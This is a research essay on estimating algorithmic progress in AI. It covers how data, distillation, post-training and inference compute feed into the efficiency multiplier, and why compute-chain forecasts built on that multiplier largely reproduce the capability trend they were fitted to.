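Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what scale dependence would do to the residual. In place of the conventional equation, capability index = A × C, they consider

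capability index = min(A, C) × C,

where min(A, C) is whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough compute to make use of them. If A is 1,000 and C is 100, in suitable units, the index is 100 × 100 = 10,000. Raising A to a million changes nothing. Doubling C to 200 raises the index fourfold, to 40,000.

Suppose a researcher assumes the conventional equation and estimates A by dividing the index by C. Whenever algorithms are ahead of compute, the index is C², so the estimate of A is C. If compute grows 5× a year, the researcher will find that algorithms also improve 5× a year, even if nobody has improved them. Once compute stops growing, the index and the estimate of A stop growing too.

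The LSTM experiments give a good reason to doubt the conventional equation. But they used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so Cunningham and colleagues go too far in saying that the experiments show "conclusively" that the equation is wrong. The measured advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute, much more slowly than under the min equation, where it would grow in proportion to compute.

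Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the same history. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had been scarce, they would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. They might have found better ways to use small training runs, as academic groups do to some extent today. Economists call this directed technical change, because the direction of research depends on which inputs are plentiful. If this is right, progress with a fixed amount of compute could be faster than the historical record suggests.

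It also matters whether researchers need large runs to discover large-scale methods. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that Tom Davidson of Forethought has argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Davidson also pointed out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than researchers had a few years ago.

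In the GPT-2 training competition described earlier, people deliberately looked for ways to train a small model with less compute. They achieved a gain of about 1.6× a year, not counting better data, while Gundlach and colleagues found only small gains from the post-2017 changes they tested. This is some evidence that directed research can reduce the compute needed at small scale. But the competitors could use ideas from companies with much larger budgets, so they may have progressed faster than a field confined to small training runs could.

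## What the multiplier contains besides algorithms

Because the efficiency multiplier A is a residual, it includes every improvement in capability that the recorded training compute doesn't explain. Epoch AI defines the progress it tracks as better algorithms, data and training techniques together. Developers have also raised A by using more compute that outsiders don't count, and by training models more directly for the kinds of questions found in benchmarks.

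### Better training data

Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, but performs far better. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Beren thinks Llama 2 would probably still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark tests.

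Developers pay heavily for such data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that hire people to write and label training examples, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Beren admits to offering no detailed evidence, but proposes gathering some by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets, with the same compute each time.

Dwarkesh Patel and Han ran a small version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public dataset, then trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They measured capability as the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0. Replacing GPT-2's recipe with that of OLMo 2, an open model from 2025, cut it by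 a factor of 3.7.

Patel and Han describe the gains from data (12.0×) and from the newer recipe (3.7×) as mostly independent, which implies a combined gain of about 12.0 × 3.7 = 44×. But they measured a combined gain of 1.57× a year, which is only 15× over six years. That 15× could be the full 12× from data and just 1.25× from the recipe, or about 4× from data and the full 3.7× from the recipe. Measured in orders of magnitude, data's share of the progress could therefore be anything from about half to nine tenths.

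The choice of benchmarks also affects this result. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests are mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, but a large one needs more text than a strict filter leaves, and repeating a small dataset dozens of times works worse than using a larger, less clean one.

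Some evidence suggests that gains are smaller at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of datasets using 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most historical web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three. The team that ran the comparison claimed a 10× gain for its own new dataset, DCLM-Baseline. The two sets of results are compatible if most of the gain came from the newest and most heavily filtered datasets.

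A 12-fold gain over six years is about 1.5× a year. That is a large part of the progress Patel and Han measured, but it can't by itself explain estimates of 3× to 10× a year. It might explain part of the 6.5-fold gap between the total that Gundlach and colleagues could account for and the total in the 2024 scaling-law study. But that study measured loss on standard texts, and data chosen to improve benchmark scores may do little to reduce that loss.

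### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation can appear to improve efficiency because researchers leave out the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. That 33-fold reduction excludes the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT couldn't have existed. Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, raises the same problem.

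On the invented scale from earlier, the reference algorithm scores 100 with 10²⁴ FLOP and 110 with 10²⁵. Suppose a developer uses it to train a large model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then trains a small model on the large one's answers with 10²⁴ FLOP. The small model scores 108, for which the reference algorithm would have needed 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The multiplier depends on how much of the large model's compute the researcher includes:

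| Compute counted for the small model | Total (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training run | 10²⁴ | 6.3× |
| Its own run and a tenth of the large model's | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3.2× |
| Its own run and all of the large model's | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.57× |

The middle row applies to a developer who trains ten small models from the same large one. Anson Ho notes in his essay for Epoch AI that researchers usually count only the small model's own training run. For a company that can collect a rival's output cheaply, the 6.3× is a real saving. But the best score available is still the large model's 110, so a forecaster who applies the 6.3× to the next frontier model will predict too high a score.

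Distillation may sometimes help the leading models too. Ho thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled its o3 reasoning model from GPT-4.5. But he doubts that distillation and synthetic data explain all of the measured progress, because some studies tried to exclude models that relied on them and still found fast progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, excluded the models it identified as distilled and found progress of 6× a year. Some distilled models may have remained, though, because developers don't always disclose distillation.

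### Post-training and the case of GPT-5

Until about September 2024, developers typically used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. This changed with reasoning models, whose developers rely on reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and cost far less.

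Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training. If that compute grows and researchers count only pre-training, they will mistake the extra compute for better algorithms. Suppose pre-training stays at 10²⁵ FLOP, while post-training starts at 10²³ FLOP and grows tenfold every four months, which Epoch AI cites as one estimate of the pace. After eight months, post-training would use as much compute as pre-training, and researchers who counted only pre-training would miss half the total.

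| Month | Post-training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | False efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²³ | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | – |
| 4 | 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1× |
| 8 | 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2× |
| 12 | 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 11× |

The last column assumes that a unit of compute is worth the same in pre-training and post-training. Leaving out post-training compute hardly matters at first, so most of the roughly tenfold gain from the first reasoning models must have come from a better method. It matters a great deal once post-training makes up most of the budget. Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that post-training could keep growing at this pace for little more than a year. The main estimate Ho could find for the yearly rate of efficiency gains in post-training was an informal 3× from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

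GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI illustrates why with rough costs. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, new techniques could match its overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, about a ninth of the total. OpenAI could in principle have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, experiments and post-training data than it had, and Anthropic's models were already outperforming its own at programming.

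A case like this raises the multiplier, A, in two ways. Suppose a new model scores 3 points more than its predecessor on the invented scale, with half the training compute, C. The 3 points imply twice the effective compute, and C has halved, so A rises fourfold. But part of OpenAI's improvement came from research compute, which C excludes because it covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

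The multiplier also depends on which models' compute the forecaster uses. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown 5× a year, but Epoch AI found that most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.55× a year. If effective compute at the frontier grew 15× a year, the multiplier grew 3× a year when calculated from the largest runs and at least 9.7× a year when calculated from those best-performing models.

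Even the compute of GPT-4.5 is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixtieth of the figure Mertens and colleagues used. At their slope, a sixtyfold error corresponds to 1.4 log-odds, enough to account for all the inefficiency they found in that model.

Each earlier GPT had been about a hundred times larger than the one before. To continue the pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. One speculative forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts some leading models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If that is right, the fall in compute was temporary. A forecaster who extrapolated GPT-5's efficiency gain and then added renewed growth in compute would probably have predicted too much progress.

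### Compute spent on answering

Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses each time it answers a question. Suppose an old and a new model both took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the old one scores 100 on the invented scale. The new one scores 104 if it writes answers of the same length and 110 if it writes ten times as much. The multiplier A is 2.5 in the first case and 10 in the second, although the difference comes from compute used to answer each question. For the same reason, Epoch AI can't use the benchmark scores of reasoning models such as o1 to estimate their training compute.

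But the cost per task can also rise because the tasks are larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing the cost with what a human would charge for the same work. An AI system that completes tasks three times as long, at three times the cost, is no more expensive relative to a human than before.

The philosopher Toby Ord agrees, but thinks the cost of the best results on METR's time-horizon tests has plausibly been growing exponentially. If that cost is growing faster than the length of the tasks, the best systems are becoming less cost-competitive with human workers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly, partly because smaller models can learn from the reasoning of larger ones. Both can be true, since the best performance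 can become more expensive while matching last year's performance gets cheaper. To keep gains from higher spending out of the multiplier, a researcher would have to compare models at the same cost relative to human labour.

### Training for the kind of test

Developers can raise a model's score by training it on the kind of question a benchmark asks, without showing it the benchmark's own questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 models that had only been pre-trained. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report practices such as adding sample instructions and answers to the pre-training data.

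At the same level of pre-training compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The team then gave every model the same extra training before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The extra training took very little compute compared with pre-training, but afterwards the newer models no longer had a significant lead, and some older models had improved from chance-level scores to well above chance.

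Changing the question format had a similar effect. The usual method on two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, is to check which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method, but gained a large one when the team rewrote the questions as multiple choice with all the options listed. On MMLU, which normally lists the options, their lead disappeared when the team switched to the probability method. So the newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice tests. Memorising leaked MMLU answers would not have given them the same lead on rewritten versions of other benchmarks.

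The team also plotted the best score at each level of compute, once for the older models alone and once for all the models. The extra training shrank the area between the two curves to a sixth of its original size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same problem on MMLU-Pro, the test behind Mertens and colleagues' estimate of 3.5× a year, so part of that estimate probably reflects better preparation for the test. Better data may also be better partly because it resembles the test. The makers of DCLM-Baseline, for example, used a popular post-training dataset as a guide when choosing which web pages to keep.

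A model that has practised more mathematics really is better at mathematics, so the newer models' advantage may still have been useful, even though the experiment removed it from the comparison by giving older models the same practice. The newer models also tended to be smaller for the same compute. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B with similar pre-training compute, and a model with about a ninth of the parameters is much cheaper to run. The multiplier for training compute doesn't measure that saving. Ho thinks that training for benchmarks should make forecasters only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent beyond the tests.

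### Byrnes's breakdown

Steven Byrnes tried to separate these sources in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). He has no experience training language models and wrote the post quickly, so his estimates of each source's size are informed guesses.

| Kind of progress | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|
| Core learning algorithms | Large gains from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, then probably less than 10× since 2018 |
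| Methods that let models take in longer texts | Probably very important, but hard to express as a multiplier |
| Software tuned to particular hardware | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, or 3× once the easy improvements are gone |
| Better data, including distillation | Important for both training and running models, with no overall figure |
| Reasoning, human feedback, images and tools | Important, but not really gains in efficiency |

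The 10× figure combines about 3× for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes and perhaps 2× for others that Gundlach and colleagues left out. Over eight years, 10× is growth of about 30% a year, while a rate of 3× a year would have compounded to about 6,600×. Byrnes attributes most of the difference from the 2024 scaling-law study to the transformer's growing advantage at larger scale.

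Byrnes also rejects Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year because it would compound to 16,000× over seven years. Part of Amodei's figure may be double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them lower the usable share of their peak speed from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the 60%, they might call this a 1.5× efficiency gain. But the company's training compute has already risen in proportion to its chips, so multiplying that increase by 1.5 would count the same gain twice.

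However, Amodei was guessing the current rate, and he cited only 1.68× a year from his team's work in 2020. If progress sped up smoothly from 1.68× to 4× a year over seven years, the total would be about 800×. That is much more plausible than 16,000×, but still far above what Byrnes allows for core algorithms.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests the reduction could be the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning software to the hardware and 8× from better data.

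Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, so by this account A rose 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7× a year. The gains could be divided differently. The competition to train a small GPT-2 quickly, described earlier, achieved about a 30-fold gain with the dataset held constant, six times the 5× that Byrnes assigns to algorithms. The competitors had a different target and used a smaller model, but their result suggests that 5× may be too low.

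### Which gains can continue

These sources of progress have different limits, even if their sum has grown steadily. Some are one-off gains. Developers can move compute from pre-training to post-training only until they reach the best balance, and software can't use more than 100% of a chip's peak speed. Other gains, such as those from expert-written data and longer answers, depend on how much developers or users are willing to pay. New algorithms depend on further discoveries.

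Suppose the multiplier A has been growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.2×, with 0.2 coming from moving compute into post-training, 0.2 from buying more data and 0.1 from new algorithms. If the move to post-training is then complete and the gain from buying data halves, A will grow by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6×. A forecaster looking only at the past trend in A could not have foreseen the slowdown.

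New sources of progress may replace the old ones. Beren thinks that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more than they did between 2022 and 2024, and may continue to do so as the easy improvements in data run out. Total progress could then stay steady for years. But a forecaster who assumes this is assuming that researchers will keep finding new one-off gains in time, which is different from assuming that the existing ones will continue.

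The supply of data is the most important case if Patel and Han are right. Most of the datasets in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment were selected from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and developers can filter a fixed archive only so far. If synthetic data can't extend it, progress in pre-training will stall, though Patel and Han see no particular reason to expect this. They also report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers might speed up this kind of progress by testing many ways of selecting data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an acceleration driven by AI research but probably wouldn't stop it.

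Beren recommends giving data its own term in forecasting models, alongside compute and algorithms. Forecasters would then need to measure data, and Patel and Han suggest starting by comparing what AI companies pay for data and training environments with what they spend on compute and researchers.

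## When a compute-chain forecast reduces to a trend extrapolation

A forecaster who estimates the multiplier from a capability trend and then uses it to extend the same trend will reproduce that trend, whatever the multiplier contains. The multiplier and the compute slope can both be badly wrong without affecting the forecast, because their errors cancel.

### The algebra

Let g be the yearly gain on a capability measure, c the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of training compute, and a the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of the efficiency multiplier. If capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, at slope k, then

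g = k(c + a).

Researchers can measure g and estimate c, but nobody observes a, so they solve for it:

a = g / k − c.

To make a forecast, they assume that compute and the multiplier will keep growing at these rates, add the two rates, and multiply by k:

k(c + a) = k(c + g / k − c) = g.

The slope and compute growth both cancel out. Even a wrong figure for c does not change the forecast, as long as the forecaster uses the same figure to estimate a and to project compute.

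The illustrative table below uses the gain of 0.55 units a year that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found for the most capable models, and assumes that compute grows 4.5× a year, so c is 1.50. The three slopes are Llama 2's, the average of the three Llama families, and Llama 3.1's.

| Slope k | Gain from compute (kc) | Gain from algorithms (ka) | Yearly growth of multiplier | Yearly growth of effective compute | Forecast gain per year |
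|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.5× | 16× | 0.55 |
| 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 5.9× | 26× | 0.55 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22× | 98× | 0.55 |

Over three years, effective compute rises about 3,800-fold in the top row and 940,000-fold in the bottom row. Both correspond to a capability gain of 1.65 units, the same gain Ho, Denain and colleagues got by extending the capability trend to October 2028. A forecast of effective compute therefore means little without the slope used to convert it into capability.

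The study's own estimates for the three Llama families add up in nearly the same way, to between 0.56 and 0.58 units a year.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker wrote down the same equation for the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Solving it for a gave 1.265, or a multiplier that grows 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×. That wide interval doesn't affect their forecast, which uses only observed growth rates:

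future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth.

If compute keeps growing at its past rate, the two compute terms cancel and the forecast is past horizon growth.

Economists have had a similar argument about production functions, which relate an economy's output to its capital and labour. According to *Aggregate Production Functions and the Accounting Identity Critique* (2013), economists kept using them despite their weak foundations, mainly because they fitted the data closely and gave plausible parameters. Anwar Shaikh was one of the first to show why a close fit proves little. In national accounts, output equals wages plus profits by definition, and if labour's share is steady, that identity can be rewritten algebraically as a standard production function. Shaikh fitted one almost perfectly to data points that spelled the word "HUMBUG". A compute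 chain likewise fits past scores because researchers choose the multiplier to make it fit, so a good fit is no evidence that it will forecast well.

### What happens when k and a vary independently

To get a range instead of a single number, forecasters often draw each uncertain quantity at random many times and see how the forecast varies. If they draw k and a independently, the errors no longer cancel. The next table combines each slope from the illustrative example with each multiplier.

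| Slope k | Multiplier grows 3.5× a year | 5.9× a year | 22× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | **0.55** | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 0.168 | 0.46 | **0.55** | 0.77 |
| 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.39 | **0.55** |

Only the pairs in bold reproduce the trend that the multipliers came from. The most extreme mismatches give 0.92 and 0.33 units a year, but capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A forecaster who believes that k is 0.20 and that the multiplier grows 22× a year should also believe that capability has been rising by 0.92 units a year, which the data do not support.

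GPT-5 scores 1.05 units above the original GPT-4 on this scale. The low forecast for three years is a gain slightly smaller than that gap, and the high forecast is a gain 2.6 times the gap. Under the study's conversion to time horizons, the low forecast implies that horizons grow 3.4× a year and the high forecast almost 30×, compared with 7.6× on the trend. Independent draws also raise the average forecast slightly, to 0.58 across the nine cells.

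Forecasters can mismatch a slope and a multiplier by taking them from different studies, even if the studies agree on the slope. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated a slope of 0.454 in log time horizon, which is about 0.12 on the Rosetta Stone study's scale and matches that study's figure for Llama 3.1. But their multiplier grows only 3.5× a year, because METR's time horizon grew 3.3× a year from 2019 to 2025 (doubling about every seven months), much more slowly than the 7.6× above. Putting their multiplier into the Rosetta Stone equation with a slope of 0.12 gives 0.33 units a year, the lowest number in the table, because the multiplier is wrong for the trend in that study.

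The same mistake can affect forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone. Reaching a milestone another 1.05 units above GPT-5 would require about 190 times more effective compute if k is 0.20 and 6,300 times more if k is 0.12. The trend reaches the milestone in 1.9 years either way, because a lower k raises both the compute requirement and the estimated growth rate. Combining the larger requirement with the slower growth rate gives 3.2 years, and combining the smaller requirement with the faster growth rate gives 1.1 years. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* lets users adjust algorithmic progress and the compute requirement separately, so they can easily choose values that imply different values of k.

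Biologists have the same problem with many more unknowns. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) discusses a model of cell signalling whose 48 parameters an earlier team had fitted jointly to 68 data points. The 95% interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. The model still made usefully precise predictions because the data tightly constrained the combinations of parameters the predictions depended on, and experiments confirmed some of them. Gutenkunst and colleagues tested 17 biological models, and all were much more sensitive to some combinations of parameters than to others. They concluded that, for many predictions, measuring parameters separately would help little unless every parameter was measured extremely precisely.

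The remedy is to sample the parameters jointly. A forecaster can draw g from its own interval, draw k, and then calculate the value of a that those two imply. If compute stays on trend, the forecast will range from about 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, however uncertain k is. *Prediction uncertainty assessment of a systems biology model requires a sample of the full probability distribution of its parameters* makes the same recommendation in its title.

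The comparison with biology overstates the case for effective compute in one respect. The cell-signalling data came from 14 experiments, and the fitted model could predict the effects of interventions. The history of AI, by contrast, is closer to a single experiment in which compute and algorithms rose together.

### Conditions for equivalence and ways out

A compute-chain forecast is equivalent to direct extrapolation under three conditions:

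- The trend, compute growth and multiplier all come from the same data, on the same capability scale.
- Capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, and the slope stays the same.
- Compute and the multiplier both keep growing at their past rates.

The most obvious way out is a changed compute path. If compute growth changes from c to c′ and the multiplier's growth doesn't, the forecast becomes

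g + k(c′ − c).

The slope now matters, because it determines how much capability the change in compute adds or removes.

A curved map from effective compute to capability can also change the forecast. Suppose a benchmark score has risen from 50% to 73% in a year. Extending a straight line gives 96% for the following year. A forecaster with an S-shaped map would convert the scores to effective compute, extend that trend, convert the result back, and get 88%. But extending the log-odds of the score in a straight line also gives 88%, without any data on compute. Here the curve only changes the scale on which the forecaster draws a straight line. It would add information if it came from experiments that show how scores respond to compute.

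Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also tried a curve under which additional compute gradually becomes less useful. It explained 97.2% of the variation within their model families, compared with 94.9% for the straight line. To match past time horizons with this curve, they had to re-estimate how strongly algorithmic progress depends on research compute. The same past trend is therefore consistent with either a straight map and steady algorithmic progress or a flattening map and accelerating algorithmic progress. A forecaster who uses the second version must decide whether that acceleration will continue.

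Another way out is to add a separate law for how algorithms improve. In the version Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use, progress depends on the compute available for experiments and becomes harder as algorithms get better. After a while, the multiplier's growth rate settles at a fixed proportion, r, of the growth rate of experimental compute. If experimental and training compute both grow at rate c, then

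g = k(1 + r)c.

The law explains why the multiplier has grown, but it doesn't change the forecast on its own. The value of k(1 + r) estimated from past data is g / c, and multiplying it by an unchanged c gives g again. The law matters when research inputs stop following their past trend. For example, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes earlier models by Davidson and Epoch AI in which automation adds to the effort going into AI research.

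The remaining way out is to take the multiplier from other data, which avoids the circularity but creates a new problem.

### Circularity or transfer

If the forecaster estimates the multiplier from the trend they want to predict, it adds nothing to the forecast while compute stays on trend. If they use a multiplier from another source, they have to assume that it also applies to the new models, scale and capability measure.

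That assumption is often doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues estimated 2.1× a year for large training runs from experiments and other published results, not from an unexplained trend. With a slope of 0.168 and compute growing 4.5× a year, this rate predicts a gain of 0.38 units a year, well short of the recorded 0.55. At small scale, they could account for a total gain of less than 100× between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5× a year, which would lower the prediction to 0.32. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a range of 16× to 60× a year, which would raise it to between 0.72 and 0.94.

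The estimates could all be right despite these mismatches, because they measure different things. For instance, the 2.1× figure leaves out post-training and better data, which could account for the missing 0.17 units. But if a forecaster adds a term for those sources and adjusts it until the total reaches 0.55, the forecast becomes circular again.

Mixing sources can also affect conclusions other than trend forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues asked how much one additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity for AI progress to keep accelerating without more compute or human researchers. They combined a multiplier that grows 3× a year, from the 2024 study of pre-training, with a slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of log compute. They also assumed that research effort had been tripling every year, so each percentage point of growth in effort yielded one percentage point of growth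 in the multiplier. They calculated that each ECI point would have to raise productivity by 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

If compute grows 5× a year, their multiplier and slope imply a rise of

6.5 × (ln 3 + ln 5) = 17.6 ECI points a year.

The best score has actually risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. With the same slope, the multiplier would match that trend if it grew only 1.7× a year. Research effort would then have been about half as productive as they assumed, and the threshold would double to about 31%. This correction is only illustrative, since the 3× and the 14 points come from different periods. It wouldn't reverse their tentative conclusion, because they put the actual figure at about 9%, but it shows that a mismatched slope and multiplier can change the threshold substantially.

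A forecaster can test transfer on past data. If k measured in one set of experiments and a measured in another together reproduced the 0.55 without adjustment, that would be good evidence for the compute chain. This is because the trend could have turned out differently, and the forecaster could not have chosen the values to fit it.

### What a separately measured slope adds

The best defence of compute-chain models is that forecasting an unchanged trend isn't their main purpose. In the illustrative example, compute accounts for 55% of the yearly gain if k is 0.20 and 33% if k is 0.12. We can find out which is closer to the truth by measuring the slope within a family of models, but not by extending the trend. The measurement helps explain why capability rose, though the on-trend forecast stays at 0.55.

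Economists have long debated the value of causal understanding. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, explains that economists take on the identification problem to predict the effects of untried policies. By the mid-1960s, many economists thought the leading attempt had failed empirically, and some turned to models that described the data more accurately but were harder to interpret causally. Direct extrapolation similarly avoids doubtful assumptions about causes but can't predict the effect of changing a cause.

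There is some evidence that the slope is stable enough to be useful. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fitted a single slope to 30 data points from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation, and 94.9% after they adjusted for how well each model balanced its size and training data. If the two families had responded very differently to compute, the fit would have been poor. But the data cover only two families, and the authors warn against assuming that the slope applies elsewhere.

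The Rosetta Stone study provides a rough check on the division of credit. The illustrative slopes imply that capability should rise by 0.25 to 0.37 units a year with compute held fixed. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a median gain of about 0.4 units a year at fixed training budgets, which fits the lower slopes slightly better. This evidence is weak because the gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 across budgets, some budgets had only three or four models, and they considered the method less reliable than their main one. However, it doesn't depend on any assumed value of k.

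The defence also assumes that a slope measured on Llama models applies to the most capable models from other companies. Even a correct slope describes only what happens when a developer adds compute to a training run without changing its methods. As Heckman points out, the effect of one cause is well defined only if it can vary while the others stay fixed. If less compute also means fewer experiments and slower algorithmic progress, a forecaster needs to know more than k to predict the effect of a slowdown.

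### How the multiplier absorbs surprises

A forecaster who re-estimates the multiplier after every result can explain almost anything. With k fixed at 0.168, here is what several possible outcomes would imply about algorithmic progress that year:

| Capability gain in the year | Growth in training compute | Implied growth of multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4.5× | 5.9× |
| 0.70 | 4.5× | 14× |
| 0.30 | 4.5× | 1.3× |
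| 0.55 | None | 26× |
| 0.10 | 4.5× | 0.4× |

Only the result in the last row would be hard for the forecaster to explain, because it implies that developers' methods became much worse. Even then, the forecaster could blame inaccurate compute figures or say that the scale understates progress at its upper end. More generally, a surprise of s units in the yearly gain changes the estimate of a by s / k. At this slope, a yearly gain just 0.12 units above the forecast doubles the multiplier's estimated growth.

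In the Rosetta Stone study, a trend line ending in September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues attribute the miss to reasoning models, which they describe as a notable algorithmic improvement. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thought better data was the likely reason capabilities had kept rising without much growth in training compute. Both explanations are plausible, and there is independent evidence that reasoning training and better data help. But the multiplier alone didn't predict either development, and it would have risen the same way if the real cause had been training compute that outsiders failed to count.

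The model can be refuted only if the forecaster limits the multiplier before seeing the result. Suppose a forecaster commits to a slope of 0.168 and a multiplier that grows between 3.5× and 10× a year. If compute grows 4.5×, capability should rise by 0.46 to 0.64 units. If compute doesn't grow, capability should rise by only 0.21 to 0.39. A gain of 0.55 with no growth in compute would then count against the model and in favour of direct extrapolation. A fair test would also require the forecaster to name the source of the compute figures in advance and not revise them just because the score was surprising.

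A developer could run a stricter test with four training runs, using an old and a new method at two levels of compute. Suppose the old method scores 2.00 at the lower level and 2.39 with ten times as much compute, and the new method scores 2.30 at the lower level. These three results determine the slope and the multiplier, so the model predicts that the new method will score 2.69 at the higher level. A clearly different score would show that no single multiplier works at both levels. The experiments on LSTMs and transformers suggest that some important improvements would fail this test.

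Outsiders could test the model too if companies published more data. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of new models, the compute used in post-training, and measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. Figures for models that departed from the compute trend would be the most useful.

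## Where published forecasting models get their multiplier

To turn growth in effective compute into a date, a forecaster needs a threshold, the amount of effective compute at which AI should reach some milestone. Errors in the multiplier cancel only if the threshold comes from the same capability trend as the multiplier. Early models took the two from unrelated sources, so they had to assume that a multiplier measured on one kind of task would hold for another. The most detailed current model gets its threshold from a capability trend, so its forecast is much closer to an extrapolation of that trend.

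### Thresholds from the brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation the training would require, based on how much a human brain performs while growing up, how much evolution performed, and how much it would take to train a neural network roughly the size of the brain. These estimates differed by many orders of magnitude.

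Cotra based the multiplier on image recognition, where Hernandez and Brown had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She slowed this to a halving every two to three years because she expected progress towards a transformative model to be less direct. Researchers working on ImageNet could test whether a change had helped, but nobody could yet train a transformative model.

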